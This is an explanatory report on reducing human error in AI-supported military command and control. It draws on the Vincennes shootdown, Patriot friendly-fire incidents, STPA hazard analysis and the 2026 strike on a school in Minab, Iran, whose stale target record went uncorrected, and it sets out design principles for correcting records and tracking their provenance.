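# Modernising command and control to reduce human error in AI-supported military decisions

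## What command and control is and how its decisions go wrong

Command and control (C2) is the arrangement of people, authority, procedures, data and communications through which commanders direct a military force. It includes the general who may order an attack, the staff who prepare the decision, the networks that connect them and the rules on who may decide what. The term has no settled definition. *Command and Control in the Future* (Black, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) starts from the British defence ministry's description of a "dynamic and adaptive socio-technical system", which gives organisation and human behaviour the same weight as equipment. A ministry that buys a faster network but keeps the same staff procedures and delegation of authority has changed only part of its C2, and mistakes may come from the parts it left unchanged.

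*Command and Control in the Future* (Ellis, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a later paper in the same series, lists fitting new technology to legacy systems as one of the challenges. Legacy systems are older systems still in use, often hard to update or to connect to newer ones. The part of C2 that deals with nuclear weapons is called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It provides warning of a nuclear attack, supports the decision on a response and carries the order.

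Governments are now rebuilding command and control (C2) around shared data and artificial intelligence (AI), partly in the hope that tired, hurried or badly informed people will make fewer mistakes. Whether this will reduce mistakes depends on what causes them.

### One decision from start to finish

In an invented example, an army brigade holds one bank of a river. A drone crew does the sensing by filming six vehicles under trees near a crossing on the far side. An intelligence analyst then has to interpret the film. The vehicles might carry bridging equipment for an attack that night, or they might be farm lorries parked in the shade. The analyst must say which, and with how much confidence.

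The planning staff turn that reading into options, which soldiers call courses of action. Each is a proposed way of carrying out a task, with its forces, timing and sequence. Here the staff might propose shelling the vehicles at once, sending a patrol at dusk, or watching for another hour. With enough time, they could test the options in a wargame, an exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. The brigade commander chooses, usually after hearing from a legal adviser. An operations officer writes up the choice as an order with coordinates, times and limits, and an artillery battery acts on it. The drone crew films the result, and that feedback starts the next cycle. A headquarters runs many of these cycles at once. On a warship under threat, a cycle may take four minutes, with one person doing several of the jobs.

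A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends an action that a person can accept or reject. It can be used at almost any stage of a decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists uses that include telling friendly from enemy forces, choosing routes, allocating supplies and generating courses of action. In the brigade's case, one program might pick the six vehicles out of hours of film and label them, and another might rank the batteries within range.

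Many armed forces want a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it is carried out. In the example, the commander meets that rule by saying yes. But if software selected the film, labelled the vehicles and ordered the options, the commander may be approving the result of steps that no person has checked. The brigade also needs a fallback mode, a simpler way of working for when software, data or communications fail. Paper maps and voice radio would be enough if the staff have practised with them.

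### Four sources of human error

People can make different kinds of error in this process, and each calls for a different remedy. Misperception is getting a wrong fact from sound evidence, as when the analyst mistakes lorries in a picture for bridging equipment. Communication fails when someone has the right fact but it reaches the person who needs it garbled or not at all. Poor judgement under stress is failing to weigh or question what one has been told because of fear, fatigue or hurry. It includes failing to decide at all, and Black and colleagues list decision paralysis with information overload and cognitive bias among the pressures on future headquarters.

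The fourth source is organisational. Staffing, procedures, displays and purchasing decisions can make a mistake likely whoever is on duty. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew were confused about which station controlled which propeller, and the bridge watch was badly fatigued. The US National Transportation Safety Board also concluded that the touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the people modernising those controls had not consulted the Navy's own specialists in human factors, the engineering of equipment around human abilities. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but did not hold the organisations behind the software to account.

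### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

All four sources appear in one much-cited case. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system linked a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles, and recorded its data on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could therefore compare the recorded data with what the crew believed, almost second by second.

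The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and commanders had since received rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Cox (2018) adds in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, that after a clash with Iran in April 1988 President Reagan widened the rules again to let American ships engage Iranian warships caught attacking neutral merchant vessels.

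The flight lasted seven minutes. The radar picked the plane up at 47 nautical miles, and about three minutes later the ship's identification supervisor reported a military transponder code, called Mode II, that matched one Iranian F-14s had used. A transponder is a radio that answers a query with a code. The airliner sent only Mode III, which any aircraft can send. The supervisor's set picked up replies from one patch of sky, called a range gate, which the operator had to move by hand. The gate stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the plane flew on. Investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far.

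An operator then typed the label "F-14" onto the track on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. Those screens showed position, course and speed but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. One officer noticed the plane slowly rising, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held back. At about 15 miles a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began reporting over the voice circuit that the plane was descending. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed this on without checking the readout on his own console. He later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers decided to fire some 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

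The US Department of Defense investigation lets readers compare the tapes with the account the ship sent up the chain of command that day.

| | Ship's recorded data at missile launch | Ship's report later that day |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Mode II (military) code | None | 1100, linked with Iranian F-14s |
| Mode III (general) code | 6760 | 6675 |
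| Aircraft type | None from the sensors; "F-14" typed in by an operator | F-14 |

Investigators traced one crew member's memory of 7,800 feet to the height of the falling aircraft 33 seconds after the missiles struck.

Communication failed both aboard the Vincennes and outside it. So many stations had joined the ship's main voice circuit that it degraded, and users had to switch between two channels. The Vincennes broadcast repeated warnings to the plane, but they did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and the pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. On the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, a crew member judged the plane to be a pilgrim flight. A shipmate recalled that they had both told the officer in charge, who did not recall hearing it.

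The way the crew was organised also mattered. Rogers had changed the ship's battle routine for the Gulf, moving his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and adding radio reporting to that officer's duties. An inexperienced officer took over the console normally used to coordinate the ship's air defence. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that this in effect removed a double check on the reports.

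Nobody has fully explained the false descent. The investigators brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, whose work pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. The investigators also thought the coordinator might have read out decreasing ranges that others heard as altitudes. *Machine Failing* reports that later examinations put more weight on information overload and awkward displays than on collective bias. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically replaced the plane's original track number, 4474, with 4131, and 4474 later referred to an American aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked for 4474 would then have received the wrong plane's altitude. The official investigation ruled out a related mix-up, in which two aircraft shared a number on the data link. But its timeline shows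 an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds and finding an aircraft 110 miles away, so the reconstruction is at least plausible.

The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role, and that Rogers had acted prudently on what he had been told. It recommended no discipline, but found that he might not have fired had he relied only on the ship's data. His superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought the last report of it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the plane was still closing, silent and unidentified. Crowe told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing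 Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Crowe's view is partly persuasive, because a plane at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and without the false report a frightened crew would still have had the label "F-14" on the screen. But the label was also a mistake, so this is more a reason to catch mistakes earlier than evidence that they were harmless.

The same seven minutes included both an error and a miscalculation. An error is a slip with a result that nobody intended, such as leaving the range gate over the airfield. A miscalculation is a deliberate decision based on a false belief about facts, consequences or an adversary's intentions. Rogers fired deliberately and hit the track he was aiming at, but he wrongly believed it was an attacking fighter. Engineers can make a range gate follow its target automatically, and the investigators asked the Navy to look into doing so. Helping a captain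 is harder when several trusted people have confirmed a false belief, because something has to test the belief before the captain acts on it.

### Whether Aegis identified the airliner

Some later accounts differ. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published in 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says the system identified a civilian aircraft, relying on a 2018 magazine article. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, has published the opposite account, in which Aegis wrongly identified the aircraft as a fighter and the crew trusted the system too much.

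The investigation supports neither version. The ship's data showed a steady climb and only a Mode III code, which fitted an airliner. But military aircraft can send Mode III too, and the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". CSET itself says that an operator, or preset rules acting automatically, assigned each track a category such as friend, unknown or hostile. On the Vincennes an operator first marked the plane as unknown and assumed hostile, and people then called it an F-14. The closest thing to a machine error was the stray military code on the supervisor's set, which the main computers never attached to the airliner's track.

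The difference matters because writers use the case to illustrate both algorithm aversion (rejecting automated advice that one should have followed) and automation bias (relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants). Aegis gave no advice about what kind of aircraft was approaching, so the crew had none to reject or rely on too much. They had accurate but badly displayed numbers, and trusted one another's spoken reports instead.

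### The case for modernisation and the case for caution

The facts of the Vincennes case are a fair argument for better machines. While the ship made a full-rudder turn at 30 knots and books slid off the desks, its computers kept an accurate record of the airliner's height. Software does not tire or lose the last reading while handling another task. It could have compared successive heights and put the word "ascending" on the big screen, a change Crowe suggested afterwards. *Machine Failing* describes how Matt Jaffe, an engineer with the contractor that built Aegis, had already pressed unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a display of how fast altitude was changing. Without one, operators in combat had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads.

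Machines can also search far more material than a staff can. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, needed only twenty people to match the performance of a cell that had relied on more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the same system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. These figures measure speed and staffing, not how often the targets were right, and a headquarters that decides faster has less time to notice a mistake.

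An AI model can fail when the conditions it meets in use differ from those in which it was trained or tested, a problem engineers call distribution shift. Older, hand-written software can suffer from a similar mismatch. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, built to stop missiles and aircraft, operated among large numbers of friendly planes. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* reports that the first 30 days saw nine missile attacks that Patriot might have been expected to counter, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If a system wrongly flagged just one in a thousand of those sorties as hostile, it would raise 41 false alarms against nine real attacks, so most of its warnings would be wrong. *Machine Failing* records that three of Patriot's twelve engagements in that war involved friendly aircraft, and that three airmen died.

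Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that systems which lighten mental work also tempt people to hand over their judgement. Kahn and colleagues explain that automation bias takes two forms: people fail to act because no alert appeared, or they act on an alert that was wrong. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice, and it can also lead to deaths if the advice was good. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note research in which people became warier of algorithms as the stakes rose. If that holds in war, staff could rely too heavily on a tool in routine work and then distrust it in a crisis, when they most need to judge its advice on its merits.

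Decisions can still go wrong with a human in the loop. CSET found that in some of the Patriot incidents, the battery was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified aircraft. According to CSET, crews trusted the system without question because of doctrine, rote training and the system's earlier successes. *Machine Failing* argues that better crews would probably not have done much better, because the system gave them so little time and information to decide whether to overrule it. The crew that shot down a British Tornado, for example, had about a minute to decide.

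## Finding where errors enter the chain of decisions

The Vincennes investigators could work from the ship's own tapes, but few headquarters have a tape showing how an old record, a hurried approval and a missed warning combine. Headquarters can still look for weak points before an accident by writing down how they make decisions now and asking where a wrong fact could go unnoticed.

### Questions to ask about each decision

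A small team can start with a recent headquarters order, from an operation or an exercise, and work backwards. For each step, the team records on a sheet what someone decided, what information that person used and how old it was, who may change that information, what check comes next, and what happens if nobody makes the check. For the invented brigade on the river, part of the sheet might look like this.

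| Decision | Input and its age | Who may change the input | Next check | If nobody makes the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the six vehicles as bridging equipment | Drone film, 10 minutes | The intelligence analyst | A second analyst watches the film | Planners receive the label as fact |
| Treat the pump house beside them as empty | Map of civilian buildings, 3 years | A mapping office at another headquarters | The legal adviser asks how old the map is | The old entry stands |
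| Fire on the vehicles | Coordinates, 25 minutes | The operations officer | The drone crew confirms that the vehicles are still there | The battery may shell an empty clearing |

The relevant age is that of the observation, because saving a file again this morning gives it a new date even if the photograph behind it is ten years old. The column on who may change the input shows where someone can see a mistake but cannot correct it. For example, a patrol that finds a family sheltering in the pump house can tell its own brigade, but the next brigade will plan from the same wrong map unless someone also tells the mapping office.

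The team should also ask what each checker looks at. A checker who only rereads the record that put a target on the list confirms that the record exists, but not that it is correct. If orders go out without legal review when the legal adviser is asleep, that review is optional in practice, even if the manual requires it. The team should therefore get its answers from logs and from the people who do the work. A harder test is to plant a false record during an exercise and see how far it gets.

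### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A sheet like this is weaker at finding errors that arise between people and machines that are each doing their job. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, deals with those cases. It is a form of hazard analysis, the search for ways a system could do harm. Traditional methods split a system into parts, estimate how often each part will fail and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that software and people do not fail at random, as a worn valve might, and that accidents can happen when no part has failed. In one of their examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. Designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's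 way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

Analysts who use STPA treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, gives instructions and receives feedback on their effects. It chooses those instructions using what Thomas (2024) calls a process model, which is its beliefs about what it controls. Those beliefs can be wrong even when the equipment works. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, the movement triggered its touchdown sensors. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

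The analysis has four steps, shown here for a staff that plans air strikes.

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is the death of civilians. One hazard is an attack on a site whose present use nobody has confirmed.
2. Draw the control structure, with arrows for who instructs whom and arrows for the feedback that comes back.
3. Take each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing when the situation calls for it, or present when it should not be. It might come too early, too late or in the wrong order, or last too long or not long enough.
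4. Work out how each unsafe instruction could come about, for example because the commander believed something false or because a report had no route to the person who needed it.

The last step of STPA depends a good deal on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal way to do it, partly because newcomers may get stuck there. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA has found everything older methods found and more, at lower cost. But they are the method's leading advocates, and identifying more possible accidents does not guarantee that fewer will happen. A more modest reason to use STPA in C2 is that many C2 failures, including the Vincennes shootdown, involved equipment that worked as designed, so a search for broken parts would have missed them.

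Thomas (2020) pairs STPA with CAST, a related method for analysing accidents that have already happened. A full CAST study of the strike on Minab would need interviews and logs that only the Pentagon can provide, but CAST's questions can still help to sort what journalists and researchers have found.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite pictures show a single compound in 2013, but by 2016 they show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving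 strike that hit Iranian school*. Military Times reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, puts the death toll at between 157 and 168. It has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, 26 school staff and five parents, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media have given 168 children and 14 adults, but some reports give 168 as the total, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children. The Airwars list of names is the firmest minimum. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles struck the site.

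The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike. By late September the government still had not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American strike. A US official quoted in CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) said investigators gave Centcom their findings in April. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon has not released them. On 22 November 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site summarising an article in The Atlantic, reported that officials had still not given the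 causes of the strike. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

The evidence therefore varies in strength. Anyone can buy the satellite images, and Airwars assembled its list of the dead from public sources. Most of what is known about events inside Centcom comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Many other outlets have repeated their reports, but that does not make them more reliable. The fullest version is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. Its sources include officials directly involved in the investigation, which gives it more weight than the accounts from March, but those officials may have reasons to stress some failures over others.

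### The record that nobody corrected

When planners drew up their targets, the main US military intelligence database still listed the school as an IRGC facility. The Los Angeles Times reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. The remarks never reached the people choosing targets.

The database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is replacing it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the replacement is years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. In 2020,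 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had pointed to long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

In STPA's terms, MIDB contained the planners' beliefs about the site, and the 2019 note was feedback that had no way to reach them. The analyst was in much the same position as the patrol at the pump house.

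A better data link is the strongest candidate for a remedy, since somebody in the US government had noticed the change seven years before the strike. But a link would only have delivered the note. Someone with authority over the record would still have had to read it and reclassify the building, and The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. Moving to MARS might not have been enough either. Straight Arrow News traces the outdated intelligence to both MIDB and MARS, which suggests that old entries had passed into the new system without being rechecked.

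Whether a second reviewer would have caught the mistake depends on what that reviewer saw. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, citing The New York Times, says that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that did not show the school. That is odd, because commercial images show the dividing walls complete by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. Either the pictures were older than reported, or someone saw the changes and did not understand what they meant. Newer pictures would have solved only the first problem.

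A reviewer who looked outside the military's own files would have had a good chance of catching the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, notes that an internet search could have prevented the strike and that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Software could run such searches for every site on a list. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. This seems a sensible use of AI, partly because a false alarm would take an analyst little more than a few minutes to check.

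### Old warnings and a short schedule

CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed warnings in important databases about outdated intelligence on possible targets and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Aydogan (2026) summarises CNN's reporting in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* and writes that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets. Analysts had begun updating the records but did not finish before the war began. They started with mobile and more threatening targets, and buildings like the one in Minab were a lower priority.

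The order of work was reasonable in one respect, since missile launchers, unlike buildings, can move overnight. But a building's use can change, and the record of a fixed site can stay wrong for years because people assume nothing has happened there.

The schedule made this worse. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault on Iran in the last days of February, which shortened the time for settling the targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this attack they did much of that work in several minutes with the Maven Smart System, the targeting software.

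More time would probably have helped most with this failure, because the analysts had not finished working through the records. If checking one site took an hour, 25 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in a working week. The hour is a guess, and some sites would take much longer, but the estimate suggests that a force that size could have checked the opening targets. More time would not have been enough if commanders had kept setting the alerts aside.

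Better data links would have done little here, because the warnings had already arrived. Extra warnings from AI might have had no more effect than the earlier ones. Changing the default looks more promising. The system could drop any site with a stale record from the list until someone verified it again. A hurried commander would then have to request an exception, and the request would record who made it and why.

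US doctrine includes a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting, but commanders can choose whether to use it. The Decoder quotes a former senior intelligence official who found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Nobody has publicly established whether Centcom used vetting. Albergotti's sources describe a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On their account, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. A second check based on the same file might not have changed the decision.

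The law is stricter than the procedure. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do so at Minab, that the failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

### The reviewers who were no longer there

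Teams working to reduce harm to civilians might also have caught the mistake. The Biden administration built up these teams after the Kabul strike to map who lived near a target and propose less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts removed about 90 per cent of the staff in several teams and left fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, though Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

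No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials in the investigation blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so planning could go ahead without one. On the brigade's sheet, such a review would be a check with nothing in the last column to stop the order.

It is uncertain whether the teams would have saved the school, as the Los Angeles Times acknowledges. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials who thought that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year, but that claim covers many operations and does not settle what would have happened in Minab. The Pentagon's "no-strike list" of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, gives a more specific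 reason to think that the cuts mattered. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the list, and that people in the Pentagon already knew it was out of date. The cuts therefore removed people who were trying to fix an existing problem.

Another human check could well have helped here, provided the reviewers had their own sources and the power to delay a strike. More time alone would not have brought the reviewers in, because someone had decided to plan without them.

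### What Maven did and what staff expected of it

The Maven Smart System is software made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of input, such as satellite images and radar data, in one display, where staff can find targets, match weapons to them and coordinate an operation. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The building in Minab was a fixed site that already had a label, so how well Maven recognises images is a separate question. That label went into Maven with the other possible targets, and the site was among those it recommended for the first day.

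Officials in the investigation said that some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials did not know where that expectation came from. This looks like the form of automation bias in which people fail to act because no alert has appeared. It seems to conflict slightly with CNN's account of alerts that commanders ignored, though both accounts could be true. The target platform may have flagged a record as old while nothing in Maven compared that record with the school in plain view. Or the people who expected a warning may not have been the ones who ignored one.

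Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract says. Palantir's position is plausible but incomplete. After the strike, the company gave Maven new functions for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, so the version that staff used in February probably lacked them. Palantir also has its own people inside Centcom's headquarters, where they are well placed to hear what users wrongly believe about the product.

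The simplest remedy for this failure would have been a plain statement on the screen of what Maven had and had not checked. More time would not have corrected the mistaken belief about what Maven had checked. A data link to the 2019 note might have made the contradiction visible, and AI that looked for contradictions would have made the belief true.

Accounts conflict over what Anthropic's AI model Claude did in the strikes on Iran. *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reported that it was used despite President Trump's order to federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic. According to Albergotti, Claude's part in Maven was to scan and summarise documents quickly. Military Times gives it a larger role, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes, and The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first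 day. None of these accounts shows what, if anything, Claude did with the Minab record. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Cooper has said that people made the final decisions about what to hit and when.

Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame, mainly the analysts who built the target lists over many years and missed the changes in the pictures. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, also criticised the command, saying there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting posts.

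The former officials are right about where the error began. Albergotti's further claim that AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake is less convincing, because the AI in use received the same wrong label and nobody reports that it flagged the error. The officials in the later investigation also listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Thomas (2015), in slides on accident analysis, warns against "root cause seduction", the habit of blaming one cause and changing nothing else. If the Pentagon only disciplined the analysts, checks on the next wrong record would still be optional, and removing Maven would not correct the record.

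### What Central Command changed

Feedback was also a problem after the strike. Analysts normally assess an attack in three stages, and the last is a review of all the relevant intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CNN's sources said that the first two stages were complete within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. They also said that Centcom had shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the delay came from failures going back years. That may explain the missing review, but not why so few people could see the lessons while the strikes continued.

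Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir eventually made dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Centcom has also added more publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

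These changes address several of the failures at Minab, and the public information could have exposed the error there. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. When it finds a wrong entry, someone has to correct it at its source, or another user may use it later. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence could still cause deadly mistakes. The published accounts do not show how many wrong entries the new functions miss, or whether commanders in a hurry can still override the warnings, as they reportedly did in February.

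## Rebuilding data, networks and lines of authority

Much of modernising C2 involves letting people correct wrong records, like the one at Minab, and getting the corrections to everyone who needs them. The table lists the parts of that work in order, using the invented brigade on the river as an example.

| Part | What changes | In the brigade |
|---|---|---|
| Data records and their owners | One office may change each record and must answer reports of mistakes | The mapping office owns the entry for the pump house |
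| Shared formats and interfaces | Programs agree on what each field means and how to exchange it | "Last seen" means the time of the observation in every program |
| Networks | Radios, satellites and servers carry the data and keep copies when links fail | A patrol's tablet can send its report by radio or satellite |
| Applications | Mapping, targeting and supply programs draw on the same record | The targeting program shows whether the pump house is occupied |
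| Staff roles | People who used to retype data get other work | A clerk who copied coordinates now chases old records |
| Rules on who may decide | Orders state who may act, who may stop an action and what happens when links fail | The legal adviser may halt the shelling until someone checks the building |

A force can decide who owns its records before it buys anything, and this is worth doing early because a shared format will pass on wrong entries as easily as right ones. Staff roles and decision rules come last because people need to try the new tools before settling who does what. A headquarters should still draft both early, or the old rules will stay in force.

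Armies often spend in a different order. The US Army's main programme, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), has four layers of technology, according to *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The transport layer moves data by radio and satellite, and the infrastructure layer supplies servers and cloud computing. The data layer gives programs a common source of information, and the application layer holds the maps and planning tools that soldiers see. For fiscal year 2026, the Army requested $1,742 million for transport, $1,211 million for infrastructure, $215 million for applications and $140 million for data.

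The data layer's share was therefore about 4 per cent. Radios for a whole division cost more than software, so the small share does not prove neglect. But correcting old records mostly takes analysts' time, which an equipment budget does not cover. Staff roles and decision rules have no separate layer. In October 2025 the Army merged the command that planned new technology with the one responsible for training and doctrine, which may help keep tools and rules consistent with each other.

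### How one correction should reach every user

Suppose a patrol finds a family sheltering in the pump house at 14:20. In a well-designed system, the patrol's report goes to the mapping office, which adds a new version of the building's entry and keeps the old one, so anyone can later see what planners knew at a given moment. The record of where data came from and who changed it is called its provenance.

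| Field | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Building number | 117 | 117 |
| Use | Pump house, empty | Pump house, civilians sheltering |
| Source | Survey map | Patrol, direct sighting |
| Time of observation | Three years ago | Today, 14:20 |
| Time of entry | Three years ago | Today, 14:31 |
| Confidence | Not stated | High that people are there, low on how many |
| Approved by | Mapping office | Duty officer, mapping office |
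| Check again by | Not stated | Tomorrow, 14:20 |

A shared building number lets the data layer send a corrected entry to every program that uses it. If the map, the targeting program and the no-strike list each have their own name for the pump house, a correction to one won't reach the others.

Anyone who has already relied on an entry needs to be told when it changes. The commander approved shelling the vehicles on the understanding that the building beside them was empty. The system should therefore find every plan that used the old entry, suspend approval of those plans and ask the commander to review them. It should also list the units that have not yet acknowledged the change, so that someone can call them.

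The battery could fire in the 11 minutes between the sighting and its entry in the record. The patrol's report should appear at once as an unconfirmed warning while the mapping office checks it. An enemy could abuse this by sending false reports of civilians near real targets, so a warning should pause an attack for a person to review, and only the record's owner should be able to change the entry.

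Confidence ratings can mislead when reports spread quickly. If three headquarters repeat a patrol's report, a screen may show three sources in agreement, although only one patrol looked. Software can avoid this by tracing each copy back to the original sighting and counting that sighting once. The sighting may still be wrong, for example if the patrol confused two buildings, but a record of its source lets later readers see whom to ask.

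Classification rules may keep a correction from reaching the people who need it. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) found that overly restrictive classification was a significant obstacle to sharing data, and the officials its auditors interviewed knew of no one working on a solution. If the news about the pump house had come from a secret satellite, an allied battery might not have been allowed to see it. The system could still have sent the battery the conclusion and the time, without the picture.

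Some users will be offline. A tablet that lost its connection at 14:25 will keep showing a building as empty even if people have since been reported inside, so it should prominently display the time of its last update. Somebody must also read urgent corrections over the radio to people working from paper or whiteboards.

### Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control

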